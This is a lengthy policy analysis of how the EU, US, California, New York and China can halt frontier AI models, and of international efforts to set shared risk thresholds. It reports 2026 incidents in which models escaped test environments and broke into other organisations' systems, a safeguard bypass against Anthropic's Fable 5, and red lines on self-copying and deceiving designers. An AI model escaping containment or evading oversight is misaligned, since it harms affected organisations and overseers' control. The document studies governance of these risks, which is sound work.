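By then the AI Office had begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

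Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains that the Commission's requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright rules, including the summaries of training data that the Act requires. The Commission sent separate requests about security to developers of the most advanced models, so the figure of more than 30 makes the safety effort look larger than it was.

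Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the security requests in October. They covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, whether outsiders can evaluate them, and how developers monitor their use (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). These questions fit the incidents well, since the models had broken out of their environments during tests.

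The Commission used its strongest language on 11 September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. In extreme cases, he said, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that publicly mentioning a recall in connection with specific incidents was new. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although that could determine whether it had anything to recall.

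On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

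In November, Uuk listed further questions from the Commission. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission may have known some of the answers from public reports and wanted formal answers to use as evidence. But if it didn't know how many incidents there had been, it was far from having a case for a recall.

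*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers.

More than three months after its first formal requests, the Commission was still at the Article 91 stage with both companies. The US government's order against Anthropic had begun and ended within a month. So far, OpenAI's two voluntary pauses have stopped more work on dangerous models than the EU's powers have.

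### Whether the Act covers a model that nobody can buy

The AI Act is a product law, and many of its rules depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU. The models that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests. In OpenAI's case, an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role, according to the company's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

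Several parts of the Act weaken the Commission's position here. Recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase to mean a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. A developer whose model escaped could argue that it had not planned such a trial, so the exclusion still applies.

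The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this reading, because the duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can arise before training ends.

There is also a practical argument for making developers assess risk before release. If the duty began on the day of release, a developer could do all its dangerous work beforehand without supervision. The recital partly addresses this, since the Act's obligations apply once a research model goes on sale, so a developer preparing a model for the EU market has good reason to assess its risks during training.

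This reasoning is weaker for a model its developer never intends to sell. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing, and that using them on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Constantin reports that other lawyers think the powers do not cover testing because of the research exemption.

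Andrš argues that companies still can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. Recital 97 partly supports this. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe might struggle to meet the first condition. If the model got into a company's customer records, the developer might not meet the second either.

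The Commission's reading is probably right for models on their way to the EU market. Applying it to a model used only for research stretches the text, and a court could rule either way. The facts may also differ between the two companies, and a model already on sale when it escaped would be much harder to exempt than OpenAI's internal one.

If the duties cover internal research, the Commission could fine a developer for a poor risk assessment, a possibility that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. But withdrawing or recalling a model would make little sense if it was never available in the EU. Pausing training and stopping use inside the company would help most in such a case, but Article 93 lists neither measure.

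The Commission could try to get the same result by requiring mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could demand, and suggested cutting off a model's internet access until the developer had dealt with the safety problems. Such an order would make some kinds of research nearly impossible for the developer. But the Commission could issue one only after an evaluation had raised serious concern.

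Pandit sees another weakness in market orders. A developer can announce that it has shut down the model and switched to another. If the fault lay in the company's test environment, the replacement might escape in the same way. He would therefore also check whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident.

EU liability law has a related problem. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't want its model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape. The second test is better for a halting rule, because hardly any developer wants its model to escape.

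### Staff and political backing

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true of its legal powers over models on the market, but it is much less true of its staffing. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

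Those 40 people have to hold the technical talks, read the developers' safety frameworks and Model Reports, judge the answers to formal requests, and evaluate models if the answers fall short. They get some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Outside experts could do more of the testing, but the Office would still need enough staff to judge their results.

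Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission must now provide "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" so that the Office can act immediately. He wants clearer rules and fines high enough to deter irresponsible behaviour, but not a ban on research. However, he described the Office's recall power as a tool for dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves the problem of internal research unsolved.

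Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, has argued that information requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to follow these requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also wrote that models attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which parts of the EU the incidents had affected.

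The case for evaluating the models next is stronger than the case for recalling them. If the companies' formal answers prove insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test their models for compliance without an alert from the scientific panel or proof that the risk is too high. A developer could much more easily challenge a recall based on the evidence made public so far. If a court overturned the first recall, the Commission might hesitate to order another, even with better evidence.

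## What can stop a model in the United States and China

In June 2026 the US government forced two leading models off the market within hours, and it has never published a threshold they had crossed. China publishes exact pass marks for chatbots, but the tests mostly cover what a chatbot says rather than what it could help somebody do. California and New York define a catastrophe in numbers, but neither lets an official halt a model that might cause one.

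### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. The US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

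Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, though its other models stayed available.

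The government never published the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The letter was prompted by a much narrower incident, in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

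Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and it used rival models as the baseline, which suits developers best. The argument is still strong in this case, because the evidence against Fable 5 was specific help that attackers could already get elsewhere. It would have been much weaker if the bypass had exposed abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

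The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

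Both grounds are open to challenge. Anthropic's customers receive a model's answers over the internet, not the model itself. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so a court may never decide the question.

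The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted the people using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also rejected harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed such a drastic order.

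Lutnick did not make any test score a condition for lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but he didn't say how low those risks had to be.

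Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the halt "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The lack of a threshold also made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by putting it on a national-security blacklist. With a published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether rival models had crossed it too.

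Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process. It objected that the standard apparently used against Fable 5 would halt every new model, since nobody can yet make safeguards that resist all attempts to get around them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale has four criteria:

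- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs
- how easily an attacker could find it.

With such a scale, both sides could have argued about something other than the word "unacceptable". Anthropic has invited comments on where the thresholds should be. But the first criterion counts other AI models as existing tools, so the same bypass would score lower each time a rival released a more dangerous model.

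### A threshold that the public cannot see

The US government has a capability threshold, but it is secret. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, would then decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

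Crossing that threshold does not require a developer to halt its model. The developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen might never reach it. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a developer has little chance of challenging a designation because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

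The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 documents, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). One of the documents is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

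Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But the government could publish the danger threshold and the consequences of reaching it without revealing the questions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office or Britain's AISI might have to wait until after a model's release to test it.

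OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the voluntary system works. OpenAI had planned a general release, but at the government's request it opened the model on 26 June to only about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

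CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the law, and OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to treat the request as an order because the same government had just stopped a rival's models with 90 minutes' notice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". In one respect the framework is worse for developers than ordinary licensing, where applicants usually know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. The think tank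 wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

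- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

These figures don't specify how likely the incident must be. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. The definition may also miss the danger that led to the June order, since hackers who direct a model at each step provide a kind of human oversight.

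California's rule on marginal risk lets a developer disregard information from its model only if people can already find it in similar form from a source other than a large AI model. So a developer couldn't dismiss its model's advice on pathogens by showing that a competitor's model gives the same advice.

The main duties under Californian law apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework with their own capability thresholds and then follow it. A company whose framework promised to pause training at a certain point could therefore break the law if it carried on. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while an EU fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

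Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The largest developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, so California may learn about an unreleased model before the EU's AI Office does. But SB 53 does not give the emergency office the power to restrict or withdraw a model.

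The compute threshold may also exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Some might still qualify because California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came much closer to a halting rule. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to stop its training and shut down every copy under the developer's control, and would have had to state in writing under what conditions it would do so. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

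Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a compute threshold, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same figure of 10^26. SB 53 mainly left out the vetoed bill's duty to be able to stop a model and its ban on releasing one that was too dangerous.

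New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

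President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes his December 2025 order as an attempt to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state rules. The order set up a team to sue states over their AI laws and attached conditions to some federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Trump also told advisers in the order to seek a federal law that would override the states, which Congress would have to pass (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Federal action does not appear to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far.

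### China's test before release

In China, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before offering many AI services to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company tests its service and submits the results to the local CAC office, which checks them before sending the application to the national office.

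A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which has since become the basis of a national standard, gives the pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

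The 31 risks include content that undermines state power or "socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business ethics, and violations of privacy. The third test stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. A model that refused 290 of 300 forbidden questions would pass the second test, but it would fail the third if it also refused 20 of 300 permitted ones.

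China's rules specify a metric, a level and a measurement, which is more than any Western government has published for a general-purpose model. The 95 per cent mark is close to xAI's limit on restricted questions and has the same weakness, because it measures refusals rather than dangerous knowledge. China's questions are also mainly about unlawful or politically unacceptable content, so a model that is very good at hacking could probably still pass.

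After a model's release in China, the legal test for suspending it has no numerical threshold. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law specifies the penalty, the CAC or another competent agency can issue a warning and order a correction. It can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious. Other laws allow harsher penalties. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, lets regulators close websites or revoke business licences for some violations. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked. None of these rules sets a score at which a suspended service may resume.

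The 2023 measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Lawyers argue that a developer can do much the same under the AI Act.

China's standards committee has begun to address the larger dangers separately. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as the loss of human control. It proposes five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The framework is guidance and doesn't set a numerical threshold or an automatic halt for any grade.

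Binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover training, which the 2023 measures leave out.

### Where the rules overlap

| | EU | US federal government | California | New York (from 2027) | China |
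|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Use by foreign military intelligence; cyberattacks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Mostly as in California | 31 risks, mainly from content |
| Metric | None in the Act; developers choose under the Code | Classified cyber tests for early access; none known for the June order | Developers choose | Developers choose | Share of answers that are acceptable or refused |
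| Level | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | Secret for early access; "unacceptable risk" for an export order | Developers choose | Developers choose | 90% acceptable and 95% refused before release; "serious" circumstances for suspension |
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Commerce Secretary for export orders; NSA director for the secret threshold | Developer, with penalties if it breaks its own framework | Developer, with penalties | CAC and other agencies |
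| What an authority can halt | Supply on the EU market | Access by foreign nationals, though courts have not confirmed this | Nothing under SB 53 | Nothing under the RAISE Act | Public release and the running service |
| Condition for restart | None in the Act | A licence, or withdrawal of the order | None | None | Correction, with no published score |

Only California and New York share a numerical definition of harm. The EU, the US federal government and both states cover some cyberattacks, so a severe attack that a model carries out by itself is the most likely candidate for a common definition. The Chinese framework also discusses cyberattacks, but the pass marks don't measure a model's ability to carry them out.

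The five authorities could agree completely that the invented model completes 40 of 100 simulated attacks on power companies with its safeguards on, and still respond differently. The Commission might find a serious concern and require better safeguards. The NSA director might designate the model, but the developer would then only be invited to share it early, though the Commerce Secretary could then send another letter. California would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. In China, the model might pass every published test.

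The Commission, the Commerce Department and the CAC can each at least try to block access to a hosted model, so this is the kind of halt they have most in common. None has a clear power to order a pause in training. The American order came closest to affecting development, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. All three would also struggle to halt a model whose weights have been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at certain chokepoints.

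The powers also differ in reach. A Commission order applies only in the EU market, whereas the American order cut off European users' access to Fable 5 although no European authority had found the model dangerous. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch". Washington can already decide, without publishing its judgement, whether Europeans may use models that run on American companies' servers.

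## Whether governments and developers can agree on a shared line

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments promised to work on common risk thresholds. Two and a half years later, some have run common tests, but they have not agreed on the level of risk at which a model must be halted. The latest proposals, from autumn 2026, have drawn most of their support from countries with few leading developers. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, have largely stayed out.

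### What the ministers promised in Seoul

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement (reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They planned to identify the points at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could take a model to those points. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, but did not promise to adopt any.

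The ministers named two dangerous capabilities. One was meaningful help to "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, which leaves out help to a government's weapons programme. The other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. They set no threshold for either, and they didn't list cyberattacks, which prompted both Washington's order of June 2026 and OpenAI's pause that August.

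The UK government, as co-host, put thresholds first among the results in its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the consultancy Access Partnership.

The deadline passed without a common proposal. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 dealt mainly with access to AI and its social and environmental effects, and set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. The United States and China both supported the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, but it concentrated on spreading AI's benefits and also set no thresholds.

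Governments made more progress on testing. In Seoul the ministers had planned for their AI institutes to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, members tested one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and languages other than English. None of the exercises set a score at which a model would fail.

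*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that the network's institutes have also narrowed their work to concentrate on cybersecurity and alignment (making AI act as people intend). This could make a common threshold easier to reach, because governments that disagree about bias can still agree that a model shouldn't attack a power grid. But manipulation and damage to fundamental rights, which the EU also polices, would need a separate agreement.

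### Ban first, define later

Campaigners for red lines want governments to agree on what no AI may do, without waiting for better risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable however well a country manages them.

The best-known list for AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines, under which an AI system must not:

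- be able to copy itself, or improve its own abilities, without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

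It is hard to tell whether the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 crossed the fourth line, because the scientists did not say how large a loss counts as "serious". An inspector would soon have trouble applying the first line too, although it looks clearer.

| Words in the line | What an inspector would need to know |
|---|---|
| "Copy" | Does starting a second session count, or only moving the weights to another machine? |
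| "Improve" | Does writing part of the training code for the next model count? |
| "Able to" | In how many attempts, with which tools, and with safeguards on or off? |
| "Explicit human approval" | Must a person approve each copy, or is a standing permission enough? |
| "Help" | Has somebody helped if they only gave the model a cloud account? |

The words "able to" matter most because copying files and starting a program on a new server are ordinary tasks for a coding agent, so a strict ban on the ability might already cover most leading models. A ban on the behaviour would be much narrower, but it would apply only after a model had copied itself. The ministers in Seoul avoided the choice by referring to a "capability or propensity".

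An inspector could apply a rule like this hypothetical one: *a model crosses the line if, in at least 5 of 100 trials with its safeguards off, it runs a copy of its weights on a computer it had no permission to use.* Governments would still have to agree on the tools and setting for the trials. The rule also doesn't cover self-improvement, which would need a separate test.

Defenders of red lines answer that diplomats can fill in such details after they agree on the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but sets no numerical limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similarly broad ban, but adds lists of chemicals, quantities that countries must declare, and an inspectorate. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines followed the same reasoning. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel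 laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, and governments are still discussing what kind of body should oversee AI.

A broad ban can make an activity shameful and give later negotiators something to build on. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Few countries openly wanted to keep biological weapons, whereas many want AI models to keep the coding skills that would let them copy themselves. Governments would therefore probably fight hardest over the details of an AI ban, because those details would decide which profitable products it stops.

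Biology also offers a milder approach. Jackson and colleagues consider the rules for "dual-use research of concern" the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern capabilities that could enable mass harm. The rules grew out of the Fink Report of 2004, which listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ resistant to treatment, that should prompt a review before anyone goes ahead. A rule that requires a review can be worded less precisely than a ban, because the reviewers can decide the doubtful cases.

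### The proposals of autumn 2026

The incidents of the summer, in which models got into other organisations' systems, produced four international initiatives within about ten weeks.

| Initiative | Early backers | What would happen at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission's president | States would meet |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | Unclear so far |
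| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | It has no common threshold |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November | The UN secretary-general | Countries would decide within a year |

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which the leaders ask UN member states to "explore" an international institution. The institution would set standards, help to verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

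Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, and any halt would depend on what the states decided there. The leaders don't specify who would set the thresholds or declare that a model had crossed one. If developers' own thresholds counted, OpenAI's finding on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks would have been a reason to meet. If the institution needed its own thresholds, it would first have to finish the work the ministers began in Seoul.

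The leaders also want "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but they ask companies to include it in their safety protocols and don't promise to require it by law. Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Only nine of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul were among the first 20 to sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan to broker a global agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

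Canada signed the call and also proposed its own body. Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). By 3 December he was calling for a board to be set up "very quickly" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

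The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and publishes recommendations, but it can't order a bank to do anything. If Canada has a similar body in mind, that body could recommend a common threshold and leave each government to enforce it. Countries would accept such a board more readily than an inspectorate, but they could also ignore it more easily.

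Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). The call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

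Two weeks later, at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But her ministry said the main message was that countries should develop AI in a human-centred way and share its benefits more evenly. Governments had already agreed to this at earlier summits.

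The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Brussels hopes a weakened President Trump will make agreement more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, though she said it would take time. A friendlier Congress could pass laws and fund joint testing, but the president can veto laws, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The EU is also working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, so several groups may negotiate similar texts at once.

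### Why Washington and Beijing hold back

At the UN on 22 September, the day after Finland published the call, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His objection has some substance, because most leading developers are American. A common limit would probably stop an American company first, and foreign governments would help decide when. Those governments would give up much less, because most have no comparable company to stop.

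The US administration objects to outside control, not to halting models as such, and had stopped Anthropic's models in June by its own decision. It also talks to China directly. AI was one of the planned topics when President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

China has signed broad declarations, such as the one in Paris in 2025, but it stayed out of the Seoul statement and the Paris Call. It wants the UN to have a central role, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, that would help poorer countries use the technology. It also objects to American limits on exports of advanced chips, and has reason to suspect that a safety agreement could serve the same purpose.

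A critic of American policy writes in China-US Focus that the United States went from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas" after Trump rescinded the previous administration's order on AI. American officials could reply that China never promised to slow down. Each government can cite the other's conduct as a reason to continue.

The United States and China have agreed on one red line for AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to stop anything it wanted to do, and the statement doesn't provide for inspections, so it is more a precedent for agreeing on wording than for agreeing on a limit.

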